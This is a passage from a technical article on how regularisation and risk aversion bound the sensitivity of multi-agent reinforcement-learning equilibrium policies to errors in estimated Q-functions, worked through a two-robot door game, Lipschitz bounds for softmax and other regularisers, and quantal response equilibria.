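# How regularisation and risk aversion bound the sensitivity of equilibrium policies to errors in estimated Q-functions

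## Estimated values, policies and equilibria

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each agent's reward depends on the others' actions, so an agent cannot simply repeat the action that has given it the highest reward so far. Many methods therefore use game theory. The agents estimate the value of every combination of their actions, treat these estimates as the payoffs of a game, and play an equilibrium of that game.

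Estimated Q-functions always contain some error, and with Nash equilibrium, the most common kind of equilibrium, a tiny error can change the agents' behaviour completely. Two modifications may prevent this. Regularisation rewards an agent for spreading its play over several actions, and risk aversion makes an agent guard against the unpredictability of the others. Game theory and convex analysis provide ways to calculate how much behaviour changes per unit of error, with and without these modifications.

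### From a Markov game to a table of payoffs

Suppose two robots carry a table towards a wall with two doors. Each picks a door without knowing the other's choice. If both go left, they get through, earn 1 each and the task ends. If both go right, they earn nothing yet but enter a corridor where they can earn something later. If they pick different doors, the table jams and both end with nothing.

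This is a small Markov game, or stochastic game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward rᵢ(s, a) for each player i when the players take the joint action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. A policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over a player's actions. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 often scales down payoffs that arrive one step later.

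The Q-function records what a joint action is worth once the future counts too:

Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and Vᵢ(s′) is what player i can expect from s′ onwards if everyone follows a given joint policy. At the doors, Q is 1 for "both left" and 0 for a mismatch. For "both right" it is the discounted worth of the corridor, a number α that the robots have to learn by going there.

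For a single agent, the Q-function settles what to do: take the action with the largest value. With several agents it does not, because the value of going left depends on where the other robot goes. The textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual way out, which is to read the Q-values of one state as the payoff table of a one-shot game, the stage game. At the doors both robots have the same table, diag(1, α):

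| | Other goes left | Other goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Go left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Go right** | 0 | α |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. For any α > 0, this game has three Nash equilibria. In the two pure equilibria, both robots go left or both go right. In the third, each robot goes left with probability α/(1 + α), which leaves the other indifferent between the doors. The expected payoff is then also α/(1 + α), which is less than in either pure equilibrium.

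### Nash Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning, for one agent, improves an estimate by looking one step ahead: it adds the reward just received to γ times the largest Q-value in the next state. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, put an equilibrium in place of that maximum. Write Q̂ for the current estimate of Q. After the players take joint action a in state s and arrive in s′, the algorithm

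1. reads the estimates Q̂(s′, ·) of all players as a stage game;
2. computes a Nash equilibrium of it, and the payoff Nashᵢ(Q̂(s′)) that each player expects there;
3. moves the old estimate a fraction η of the way to the new target: Q̂ᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q̂ᵢ(s, a) + η [rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ(Q̂(s′))].

The players also play an equilibrium of the estimated stage game, apart from some random exploration. Estimation error therefore affects the equilibrium computation both when they choose actions and when they form their next estimates.

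Suppose γ is 0.9, the estimate of α is 0.98, and the robots always select the better equilibrium. They go left, and the state just before the doors receives a target of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. After a few more trips the estimate rises to 1.02, so the robots go right and the target becomes 0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918. A change of 0.04 in one entry has changed the target by 0.018 and reversed the policy.

The value changed so little because the robots receive the same payoffs. If "both left" instead gave them 2 and 1, and "both right" gave them 1 and 2, the two outcomes would tie under a rule that maximises the total. The slightest error could then change the first robot's value from 2 to 1, and the targets in earlier states would change abruptly too.

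Hu and Wellman's proof that the estimates converge requires strong conditions on the stage games that arise during learning. Either all of them must have a global optimum, which gives every player its highest possible payoff, or all must have a saddle point, an equilibrium at which any one player's deviation benefits the others. Albrecht and colleagues think either condition is unlikely to hold in even one of these stage games, let alone all of them. The door game has a global optimum for every positive α, but its policy still reverses at α = 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes convergence with unlimited data but doesn't bound how much the policy changes for a given error during learning.

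Hu and Wellman ran the algorithm on two small grid games whose stage games did not meet the conditions. Learning converged consistently in the first, which has a single equilibrium Q-function, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. Two games are weak evidence, but the results are consistent with the explanation of divergence in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which is that when a stage game has several equilibria, different agents may base their updates on different ones.

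Later work has applied the scheme to larger problems. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) adapts it to deep learning for the board game Diplomacy. Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo (2023) replace the table of Q-values with a linear function of features, so that their algorithm can handle very many states. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that this algorithm must solve for a Nash equilibrium in every stage game and every episode, using values that necessarily contain error. The equilibrium step can amplify errors that the algorithm itself has introduced.

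### Measuring change

Calling an error "small" requires a measure of size. For a vector x, the ℓ1 norm ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the ℓ2 norm ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the sup norm ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value. The sup norm of Q̂ − Q, written δ, is the largest error in any entry of Q̂. If a robot switches from always going left, (1, 0), to always going right, (0, 1), its strategy changes by 2 in the ℓ1 norm, √2 in the ℓ2 norm and 1 in the sup norm. No two mixed strategies can be further apart in any of these norms.

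The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If a rule turns payoff tables into policies and has Lipschitz constant L, then

‖π(Q̂) − π(Q)‖ ≤ L ‖Q̂ − Q‖

for every pair of tables, where π(Q) is the policy that the rule returns for Q. The constant depends on the norms on both sides, sometimes heavily. Take two players with ten actions each. One player's table has 100 entries, and if each is off by δ, the error is δ in the sup norm and 10δ in ℓ2. A strategy with ten entries can be √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long in ℓ1 as in ℓ2. So a bound with L = 1 in ℓ2 on both sides guarantees only about 32 once the error is in the sup norm and the policy in ℓ1. Gonzales and colleagues use that last pair, ℓ1 for policies and sup for Q-values. Constants from papers with different norms are not comparable until someone has converted them.

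Strong convexity is curvature of at least a fixed amount in every direction. A function f is strongly convex with modulus μ > 0 in a given norm if, for all points x and y and every t between 0 and 1,

f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y) − (μ/2) t(1 − t) ‖x − y‖².

For a smooth function f of one variable, strong convexity with modulus μ means that the second derivative never falls below μ. The modulus also depends on the norm. For vectors with k entries, ½‖x‖₂² has modulus 1 in the ℓ2 norm but only 1/k in the ℓ1 norm.

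A player's expected payoff is linear in its own mixed strategy, since it is a weighted average of the payoffs to the single actions. The best reply is therefore normally at a corner of the strategy set, and it jumps to another corner when a different action becomes best. A regulariser adds curvature through a convex function h of the player's mixed strategy, and the player maximises its expected payoff minus λh. The weight λ, called the temperature, sets the strength of regularisation, and a larger λ makes play more random. Gonzales and colleagues write 1/ε for λ, while other papers in the same literature write ε for λ, so a larger ε can mean either weaker or stronger regularisation.

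The parameter τ controls risk aversion, and a larger τ means more aversion. In the standard case, an imagined adversary may shift the opponents' strategy from q to p, subject to a penalty of KL(p‖q)/τ, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p departs from q. Increasing τ reduces the penalty for a given shift. Gonzales and colleagues also define τ in this direction, but they discuss their experiments as if a smaller τ meant more aversion.

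### The jump at α = 1

Suppose the robots in the door game always select the better of the two pure equilibria. Gonzales and colleagues use this game to show that such a rule has no finite Lipschitz constant. For a small positive t, the tables for α = 1 − t and α = 1 + t differ by 2t in one entry, but each robot's policies differ by 2 in ℓ1, the full width of the strategy set. The ratio of the policy difference to the table difference is 1/t, which is 100 for t = 0.01 and 1,000 for t = 0.001, and grows without limit as t approaches zero.

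If the robots hold separate estimates, the jump can make them choose different doors. When one robot's estimate is 0.99 and the other's is 1.01, each heads for the door it estimates to be better, and the table jams.

Gonzales and colleagues add that the instability does not come from a particular selection rule but from the multiplicity of equilibria itself. For this family of games that is too strong. "Both left" is an equilibrium for every α > 0, so a rule that always returns it never moves, and its Lipschitz constant is zero. (It is also a poor rule when α is 5.)

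A slightly larger family of tables shows that every rule that picks one Nash equilibrium per table jumps somewhere, so none has a finite Lipschitz constant over all tables. Let "both left" have payoff 1 − t and "both right" have payoff t, with mismatches still at 0. When t is negative, going left is best whatever the other robot does, so the only equilibrium is "both left". When t exceeds 1, the only equilibrium is "both right". For t strictly between 0 and 1 both exist, along with a mixed equilibrium in which each robot goes left with probability t. A rule without jumps would have to pick "both left" for negative t and keep picking it for every t below 1, because the other two equilibria lie at a distance from it. But it would also have to pick "both right" at t = 1, because that is the only equilibrium for every t above 1.

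### Why most equilibria stay where they are

An individual Nash equilibrium can still be robust to estimation errors. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by switching to any other action. Suppose the smallest such loss is g. Errors of at most δ per entry change the difference between two payoffs by at most 2δ, so if δ < g/2, the same policies form a strict equilibrium of the estimated game.

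With α = 0.98, both pure equilibria at the doors remain equilibria under any error below 0.49, but errors just above 0.01 can reverse which one looks better. Such sensitivity comes from having multiple equilibria, together with ties, either between equilibria or between a player's own actions.

The set of equilibria is upper hemicontinuous in the payoffs. This means that if a sequence of estimated tables converges to the true table, and the players choose an equilibrium of each estimated table, then any limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium of the true table.

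But the picks may alternate between two limits that are both equilibria of the true game. If α = 1 and its estimates fall alternately just above and just below 1, the robots switch between the doors for ever, and each pick is an exact equilibrium of the true game. Upper hemicontinuity keeps the picks near the set of equilibria, but if that set has several separate points, the picks can still jump between them.

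A continuous selection needs more than upper hemicontinuity, and lower hemicontinuity, the other half of continuity, often fails. Lower hemicontinuity would require every equilibrium of the true table to have an equilibrium close by in every nearby table. In the family with payoffs 1 − t and t, "both left" is still an equilibrium at t = 1, where a robot whose partner goes left earns 0 at either door, but there is no equilibrium near it when t is slightly above 1. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) shows that, in general, the space of payoffs divides into regions, and the equilibrium set varies continuously inside each region but discontinuously at the boundaries. The boundaries have measure zero, so a table drawn at random almost never lies on one. However, a learner's estimation errors can carry it across a boundary whenever the true table lies within δ of one.

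*Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games* (Feinstein, 2020) is also motivated by the concern that people calibrate the parameters of games from data. In its example, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1. The first player's best reply is x times the second's number, capped at 1, and the second's best reply is to match the first. For x < 1, the only equilibrium is (0, 0). At x = 1, every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium, and for x > 1, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are. The pair (½, ½) is therefore an equilibrium only at x = 1. Each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own number, so curvature for each player separately does not rule out such abrupt changes in the equilibria.

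Feinstein notes that if every game in a family has exactly one equilibrium, and the strategy sets are compact (closed and bounded, as mixed strategies over finitely many actions are), the equilibrium moves continuously as the game changes. But a small error in the payoffs can still move it a long way. Suppose two robots each choose the left or right door. The first wins an amount w from the second if they pick the same door, and loses w to the second if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to go left half the time. If the first robot's payoff for "both left" rises by a small δ, the second robot's equilibrium probability of going left falls by about δ/(8w), a change of δ/(4w) in ℓ1. That is 25 times the error when w is 0.01, and the factor grows without limit as w shrinks. A bound that holds for all payoff tables therefore needs a source of curvature other than the payoffs.

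## One decision-maker: how curvature bounds the response to an error

Suppose one of the robots at the doors has a partner that goes left half the time, whatever happens. The robot then faces an ordinary choice between going left, worth ½, and going right, worth α/2. If its estimate of α rises from 0.98 to 1.02, the estimated value of going right rises from 0.49 to 0.51, and a robot that always takes the better door switches from left to right. So the policy can jump even when nobody else adapts.

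The optimal policy is discontinuous wherever two actions tie for best, even if the agent plays all the best actions with equal probability. Xu (2025) proves this in *The Policy Cliff*, which studies how language models trained by reinforcement learning respond to small changes in their rewards. At an exact tie the robot would play (½, ½), but the slightest error in favour of one door would make it choose that door for certain, a change of 1 in ℓ1.

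A regulariser makes the transition gradual. If the robot subtracts λ = 0.1 times the negative entropy of its strategy, it goes left with probability 0.525 before the change in its estimate and 0.475 after it. The policy moves by 0.1 in ℓ1, compared with 2 for the unregularised policy.

### The proof

Write q for the vector of action values, π for the player's mixed strategy and ⟨q, π⟩ for the expected payoff, the sum of q(a)π(a) over actions. The player maximises

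F(π) = ⟨q, π⟩ − λh(π),

where h is strongly convex with modulus σ in some norm ‖·‖. The matching way to measure errors in q is the dual norm ‖z‖\*, the largest value of ⟨z, x⟩ over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1. The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the sup norm, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. By this definition, ⟨z, x⟩ is never more than ‖z‖\* ‖x‖.

Let π be the best policy for q, and π′ the best policy for q′. Then

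‖π − π′‖ ≤ ‖q − q′‖\* / (λσ).

The proof takes six lines.

1. The expected payoff is linear, so all the curvature of F comes from λh. For any policy x and any t between 0 and 1, F(tx + (1 − t)π) ≥ tF(x) + (1 − t)F(π) + (λσ/2) t(1 − t) ‖x − π‖².
2. Because π maximises F, the left side is at most F(π). Subtract (1 − t)F(π) from both sides, divide by t and let t go to zero. This gives F(π) ≥ F(x) + (λσ/2)‖x − π‖², so a policy far from the best one must be clearly worse.
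3. Put x = π′: ⟨q, π⟩ − λh(π) ≥ ⟨q, π′⟩ − λh(π′) + (λσ/2)‖π − π′‖².
4. The same argument for q′, with the roles exchanged, gives ⟨q′, π′⟩ − λh(π′) ≥ ⟨q′, π⟩ − λh(π) + (λσ/2)‖π − π′‖².
5. Add lines 3 and 4. The terms in h cancel, leaving ⟨q − q′, π − π′⟩ ≥ λσ‖π − π′‖².
6. The left side of line 5 is at most ‖q − q′‖\* ‖π − π′‖. Dividing by λσ‖π − π′‖ gives the bound. (If the two policies coincide, there is nothing to prove.)

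Lines 3 and 4 are the two optimality conditions. Under its own values, each policy scores higher than the other by a margin that grows with the square of the distance between them. With λ = 0, line 5 shows only that ⟨q − q′, π − π′⟩ is non-negative. The policy then shifts towards actions whose values have risen relative to the rest, but nothing limits how far it shifts.

The proof doesn't use the fact that π is a probability distribution, so it holds on any convex set of decisions. *Smooth Learning with Hard Constraints via Legendre-Regularized Policies* (2026) uses the same construction for decisions other than mixed strategies. A trained model predicts the parameters of a strongly convex optimisation problem, and the solution of that problem is the decision. The paper contrasts this with "plug-in" policies, which put the predictions into the unregularised problem.

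The proof requires q and q′ to stay fixed while the player optimises. When other players also adapt, each player's values depend on everyone's policies, and curvature in one player's objective is no longer enough to bound the response.

### The policy as the slope of the value

Convex analysis offers a second route to the same bound. The convex conjugate of λh is the best regularised payoff that the player can obtain, as a function of q:

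Ω\*(q) = max over π of [⟨q, π⟩ − λh(π)].

Without a regulariser, the optimal value is the largest entry of q. With two actions, its graph consists of two planes that meet in a crease along the line q₁ = q₂. The planes have the same height at the crease, so the value barely changes when a small error in q crosses a tie, but the slope, which is the policy, jumps.

Suppose the values change from q to q′ and the player keeps its old policy π. Its regularised payoff becomes Ω\*(q) + ⟨q′ − q, π⟩. The player can do at least as well by adapting its policy, so Ω\*(q′) is at least this large. The plane with slope π therefore touches the graph of Ω\* at q and lies nowhere above it. Strong convexity of Ω makes the maximiser unique, so there is only one such plane, and π is the gradient of Ω\* at q.

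A Lipschitz constant for the policy therefore limits how fast the gradient of Ω\* can change, a property called smoothness. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2020), in *Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games*, use the standard duality result that if a regulariser has modulus ρ in some norm, the gradient of its conjugate has Lipschitz constant 1/ρ, with the dual norm on the input. Here ρ is λσ, which gives the bound of the six-line proof. In one dimension, for example, the conjugate of ½cx² is y²/(2c), so a curvature of c becomes a curvature of 1/c. The converse also holds. If a policy obtained from a convex regulariser has a finite Lipschitz constant L over all possible values, the regulariser must have a modulus of at least 1/L, so curvature is necessary as well as sufficient for this kind of stability.

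Anahtarci and colleagues needed the result for mean-field games, in which one agent responds to the average behaviour of a very large population. Their learning method converges only if a small change in the population cannot cause a large change in the agent's best policy. In earlier work they had to assume that the function being optimised was strongly convex and had a Lipschitz gradient. Adding a regulariser let them prove that the policy was Lipschitz instead of relying on that assumption.

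The regulariser comes from the theory of regularised Markov decision processes, which Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) developed for single agents in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. Several successful algorithms already used regularisation, but each had its own derivation. Soft Q-learning and soft actor–critic added entropy, and Trust Region Policy Optimization penalised the divergence between successive policies. Geist and colleagues subtracted a general strongly convex function from the expected value in every state. The maximum in the usual one-step update then becomes that function's conjugate, the greedy policy becomes the gradient of the conjugate, and these algorithms or close variants of them become special cases. *Nash Q-learning* replaced the same maximum with an equilibrium, so regularised equilibrium methods combine both changes.

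Geist and colleagues state that the gradient is Lipschitz but do not work out the constant, because they were interested in how much value an algorithm loses through its errors. They found the same bound on that loss with regularisation as without it, "no better nor worse". They concluded that this justifies studying regularised problems but does not explain why the algorithms do well in practice. Since their analysis gives no reason to expect better values from regularisation, the case for it here is that it limits how far an error can move the policy. Conjugates have since become routine in this field. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) uses them for large state spaces, and *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) uses them for agents that observe only part of the state.

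### Comparing regularisers

The choice of h matters as much as the choice of λ. Suppose the player has k actions, and we measure errors in q by the sup norm and changes in policy by the ℓ1 norm, as Gonzales and colleagues do. The bound then depends on h through its modulus in the ℓ1 norm.

For negative entropy, h(π) = Σ π(a) log π(a), and the best policy is the softmax, which plays each action with probability proportional to exp(q(a)/λ). The amount by which h(x) exceeds its tangent plane at y is KL(x‖y). Pinsker's inequality, KL(x‖y) ≥ ½‖x − y‖₁², then shows that h is strongly convex with modulus 1 in ℓ1, whatever the number of actions. The policy therefore changes by at most δ/λ in ℓ1.

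The squared Euclidean norm, h(π) = ½‖π‖₂², gives the sparsemax policy, which can assign poor actions zero probability. The modulus of h in ℓ1 is only 1/k, so the bound for the sup and ℓ1 pair is kδ/λ. This bound is close to the policy's actual behaviour. For example, suppose ten actions have equal value and λ = 0.1, and then five of the values rise by 0.01 and the other five fall by 0.01. Sparsemax drops the five worse actions altogether, a change of 1 in ℓ1, while softmax changes by about 0.1.

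Tsallis entropy connects these two cases. With index κ between 1 and 2, take h(π) = (Σ π(a)^κ − 1)/(κ(κ − 1)). As κ approaches 1, h becomes negative entropy, and at κ = 2 it is ½(‖π‖₂² − 1), the Euclidean regulariser up to a constant. The second derivative of h in each entry is π(a)^(κ−2), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a modulus of k^(1−κ) in ℓ1.

The log barrier, h(π) = −Σ log π(a), is more strongly curved than any of these. Its curvature is smallest, with modulus 2, when two actions share nearly all the probability and some of it moves from one to the other.

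| Regulariser | Policy | Modulus in ℓ1 | Bound on ℓ1 change per unit of sup-norm error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | Softmax | 1 | 1/λ |
| Squared Euclidean norm | Sparsemax | 1/k | k/λ |
| Tsallis entropy, 1 < κ < 2 | Between the two | k^(1−κ) | k^(κ−1)/λ |
| Log barrier | Every action keeps some probability | 2 | 1/(2λ) |

For sparsemax and Tsallis entropy, the constants are exact when k is even and slightly too large when it is odd.

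The table compares regularisers at equal λ, which favours those that impose large penalties. Over the whole strategy set, λ times the negative entropy varies by λ log k, and λ times half the squared Euclidean norm varies by λ(1 − 1/k)/2. With ten actions, λ could therefore be about five times as large for sparsemax as for softmax with the same range of penalties, which would reduce sparsemax's disadvantage from a factor of ten to a factor of two. With two actions, the same adjustment makes sparsemax more stable than softmax. The adjustment isn't possible for the log barrier, because its penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

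Strict convexity alone does not guarantee a finite constant. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) analyses general regularisers and requires only that their curvature be positive at every policy that gives all actions some probability. Tsallis entropy with κ = 3 meets this condition. But with three or more actions, its curvature along shifts of probability between two actions approaches zero as both actions' probabilities approach zero. A small error in the two actions' values can then change their probabilities by an arbitrarily large multiple of the error.

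A common alternative to entropy is KL(π‖π₀), the divergence from a fixed reference policy π₀. Xu notes that this is the most common regulariser for fine-tuning language models, with the original model as the reference. The KL penalty differs from negative entropy only by a term linear in π, which has no curvature, so the modulus is still 1 and the constant is still 1/λ.

The choice of norm can greatly change the guarantee. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) treat a cooperating team as one decision-maker that chooses a joint action. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the state, and prove that the Q-function then changes by at most L per unit of state. They then use softmax to show that some nearly optimal policy also changes gradually. Their bound on its rate of change is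 k log k · L/ε, where k is the number of joint actions and ε controls the loss in value. The ℓ1 bound removes the factor k. Softmax with temperature λ changes by at most L/λ per unit of state, and its expected payoff is at most λ log k below that of the best action, so setting λ = ε/log k gives a bound of log k · L/ε. For five agents with ten actions each, there are 100,000 joint actions, and the bound falls from about 1.15 million times L/ε to about 11.5 times L/ε.

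### Where softmax is most sensitive

With two actions, softmax plays the first with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(q₁ − q₂)/λ)),

and p changes by p(1 − p)/λ per unit of change in the gap q₁ − q₂. Raise q₁ by a small δ and lower q₂ by δ. The gap grows by 2δ, p grows by about 2p(1 − p)δ/λ, and the other probability falls by the same amount. The ℓ1 change is therefore about

4p(1 − p) δ/λ.

At the uniform policy, p is ½ and the change is δ/λ to first order, so no constant smaller than 1/λ holds for all q.

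Xu extends this calculation to any number of actions. The most damaging small error of a given size raises the values of some actions by δ and lowers all the others by δ. If p is the total probability of the raised group, the factor is again 4p(1 − p). The factor reaches 1 only if the actions can be split into two groups of equal total probability.

When one action is clearly better, no such division exists and the policy is much less sensitive. If the better of two actions leads by 5λ, softmax plays it with probability 0.993 and the factor is 0.027. If it leads by 10λ, the factor is below 0.0002. The factor falls roughly exponentially in the lead divided by λ. Sparsemax with two actions stops responding once the lead exceeds λ, because it already plays the better action with certainty.

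Stronger regularisation always reduces the policy's worst-case sensitivity over all possible Q-values, but it can make the policy more sensitive at a particular decision where one action was already clearly better. Suppose the better action leads by 0.1. At λ = 0.01, a very small error changes the policy by at most 0.018 times the error's size. This maximum ratio rises to about 9 at λ = 0.065, then falls to about 1 at λ = 1. Over the same three settings, the general bound 1/λ falls from 100 to about 15 to 1.

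Low local sensitivity does not protect against errors large enough to reverse the order of the actions. If the estimated value is 0.06 too low for the better action and 0.06 too high for the worse one, the lead of 0.1 becomes a deficit of 0.02. The policy then changes by 1.76 at λ = 0.01, 0.80 at λ = 0.065 and 0.06 at λ = 1. An agent that knows only the size of its errors, and not the gap between the true values, has to rely on the general bound.

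Two policies can never differ by more than 2 in ℓ1, so the bound δ/λ is trivial once it reaches 2. With λ = 0.01, this happens at an error of 0.02. To guarantee that the policy changes by at most 0.2, λ must be about five times the largest error.

A sharper inequality takes account of the width of the strategy set. The Hilbert distance between two distributions is the largest logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, minus the smallest. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, proved that two distributions at Hilbert distance H differ by at most 2 tanh(H/4) in ℓ1, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. They were writing for probabilists, but the result fits softmax exactly. For two softmax policies, each log-ratio is the change in that action's value divided by λ, plus a constant that is the same for all actions. So H is the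 largest change in value minus the smallest, divided by λ, which is at most 2δ/λ. Hence

‖π − π′‖₁ ≤ 2 tanh(δ/(2λ)).

For small errors, this bound is nearly equal to δ/λ. It is 0.92 when δ/λ is 1 and 1.52 when δ/λ is 2, and it stays below 2 for errors of any size. With two actions, the policy changes by exactly the bound when an error turns one action's lead of δ over the other into a deficit of δ.

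Adding the same number to every value leaves the Hilbert distance H at zero and the policy unchanged, so an agent that overestimates all its actions equally still plays correctly. In the opening example, only one of the two values changed, by 0.02, and the policy moved by 0.1, half the general bound of 0.2. To first order, the policy would move by the full 0.2 only if the other value fell by 0.02 at the same time.

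### The constant of one half

A recent result appears to improve on these bounds by a factor of two. In *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, Nair (2025) proves that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is 1/(2λ) in every ℓp norm, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and the sup norm. (Nair writes λ for the inverse of the temperature, so the constant appears there as λ/2.) Earlier papers had usually assumed a constant of 1 in ℓ2 at a temperature of 1, and one had reported ¼. Nair shows that ½ is the smallest valid constant.

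The constant differs from 1/λ only because Nair measures the values and the policy in the same norm, while the bound above uses the sup norm for values and ℓ1 for policies. Both constants appear in one example. If the policy is initially uniform over two actions and the values change by (δ, −δ), with δ small, the probabilities change by about δ/(2λ) and −δ/(2λ).

| Norm for the values | Size of the error | Norm for the policy | Size of the change | Ratio |
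|---|---|---|---|---|
| sup | δ | sup | δ/(2λ) | 1/(2λ) |
| ℓ2 | √2 δ | ℓ2 | √2 δ/(2λ) | 1/(2λ) |
| ℓ1 | 2δ | ℓ1 | δ/λ | 1/(2λ) |
| sup | δ | ℓ1 | δ/λ | 1/λ |

A bound stated in total variation also has the constant 1/(2λ), but there the factor of 1/2 arises because total variation is half the ℓ1 distance.

Nair's constant cannot replace 1/λ when the error is known only in the sup norm. With k actions, an error of up to δ in each entry can have an ℓ1 norm of kδ, so converting Nair's ℓ1 bound gives kδ/(2λ). For ten actions, that is five times the direct bound δ/λ. But if a learning algorithm controls its errors in ℓ2, Nair's result is better. In terms of the six-line proof, Nair's result means that negative entropy has modulus 2 in ℓ2 for changes within the strategy set.

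Nair also perturbed the inputs to softmax policies in two standard control tasks, CartPole with two actions and LunarLander with four, at 25,000 states visited by a randomly initialised agent. In CartPole at a temperature of ¼, the measured constant was 1.9996, just below the theoretical limit of 2. That limit was already proved, so the experiment adds only that inputs from a real task can come close to it. A randomly initialised agent probably has little preference between its actions, which is when softmax is most sensitive. A trained agent that clearly prefers one action in most states should give a much lower figure.

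## Several decision-makers: why the whole game must be strongly monotone

With a fixed partner, a regularisation weight of λ = 0.1 kept the change in a robot's policy to 0.1 in ℓ1 when its estimate of the corridor's worth rose from 0.98 to 1.02. If the partner also adapts, with the same estimates and regulariser, and the robots select the better equilibrium, each goes left with a probability above 0.9999 before the change and below 0.0001 after it. Each robot's policy then changes by almost 2 in ℓ1, as it would without a regulariser.

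The one-agent bound does not cover games with several decision-makers. In a regularised game, each player's policy is a smoothed best reply to the other players' policies. When this holds for every player at once, the policies form a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. If the regulariser is entropy, every reply is a softmax.

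An error in Q̂ changes each player's policy directly. When one player's policy changes, the other players' values change, so they adjust too, and their adjustments change the first player's values again. The equilibrium is the fixed point of this loop, but the one-agent bound limits the change in only one step.

### How two robots amplify an error

Set the corridor's worth to 1, so that both robots earn 1 if they pick the same door and 0 if they don't. Each robot's regularised payoff is strongly concave in its own strategy for every λ > 0. If the partner goes left with probability y, going left is worth y and going right is worth 1 − y, a gap of 2y − 1. The softmax reply is to go left with probability

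x = 1/(1 + exp(−(2y − 1)/λ)).

The reply rises with y, so both robots must use the same probability in equilibrium. If x were larger than y, the first robot would be giving the larger reply to the smaller probability, which is impossible when the reply is increasing. An equilibrium is therefore a solution of the equation with y = x.

Going left half the time is always an equilibrium. The slope of the reply is 1/(2λ) there and smaller everywhere else. If λ is at least ½, the slope never exceeds 1 and there is no other equilibrium. If λ is below ½, there are two more. At λ = 0.25, the probabilities of going left in the three equilibria are about 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02.

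Now introduce an error that favours the left door. Raise each robot's estimated payoff for going left by d/2 and lower its payoff for going right by d/2, whatever the other robot does, so that the gap becomes 2y − 1 + d. Call d the tilt. If the partner stayed at ½, a small tilt would move the robot's probability of going left by d/(4λ). But the partner has moved too, and each further round of adjustment is 1/(2λ) times the one before. For λ > ½ the total is

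d/(4λ) × (1 + 1/(2λ) + 1/(2λ)² + …) = d/(4λ − 2).

| λ | Change per unit of tilt, partner fixed | Change per unit of tilt, both adapting | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 25 | 51 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 1.33 |

At λ = 0.6, interaction makes the robots six times as sensitive as a lone player with the same regulariser. In the norms used earlier, the error is δ = d/2 and the policy changes by twice the change in probability, so the sensitivity constant rises from 1/λ for a lone player to 1/(λ − ½) for the robots.

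At λ = ½, the equilibrium is unique and changes continuously with the tilt d, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant. For small d, the probability of going left differs from ½ by about half the cube root of 3d. A tilt of 0.001 changes the probability by 0.072, which is 72 times the tilt, and a tilt of one millionth changes it by about 7,200 times the tilt.

The same reasoning applies to every two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, whatever the number of actions. The joint smoothed best response maps a pair of policies to the pair of softmax replies.

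1. If the opponent's policy changes by c in ℓ1, the difference between the values of any two of the player's actions changes by at most c.
2. Softmax ignores a shift common to all values, so this has no more effect than an error of c/2 in each value. By the one-agent bound, the reply changes by at most c/(2λ).
3. If λ > ½, the map brings any two pairs of policies closer together by at least a fixed factor. Such a map is called a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point.
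4. Let D be the larger of the two players' policy changes when the payoffs contain errors of up to δ. The direct effect is at most δ/λ and the indirect effect at most D/(2λ), so D ≤ δ/λ + D/(2λ), which gives D ≤ δ/(λ − ½).

The door game reaches this limit for small errors, so it is a worst case for two players. The threshold scales with the payoffs, so if Q-values lie between 0 and M, λ must exceed M/2. With rewards of up to 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, M can be 10, in which case the guarantee requires λ > 5.

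A contraction also makes the equilibrium simple to compute, because repeated replies converge to it from any starting point. In *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, Bland and Turocy (2024) note that this iteration works when play is random enough but is not guaranteed to converge in general. They recommend numerical continuation, which follows the equilibrium step by step as λ changes.

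### A condition on the whole game

The contraction condition counts only the size of each response, not its direction, so every interaction makes it harder to satisfy. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) gives a condition that also accounts for direction.

Write z for the policies of all players together, and uᵢ(z) for player i's expected payoff. Each player minimises the cost Jᵢ(z) = λh(πᵢ) − uᵢ(z). The game's gradient operator G collects the gradients of these costs, each taken with respect to that player's own strategy:

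G(z) = (∇₁J₁(z), …, ∇ₙJₙ(z)).

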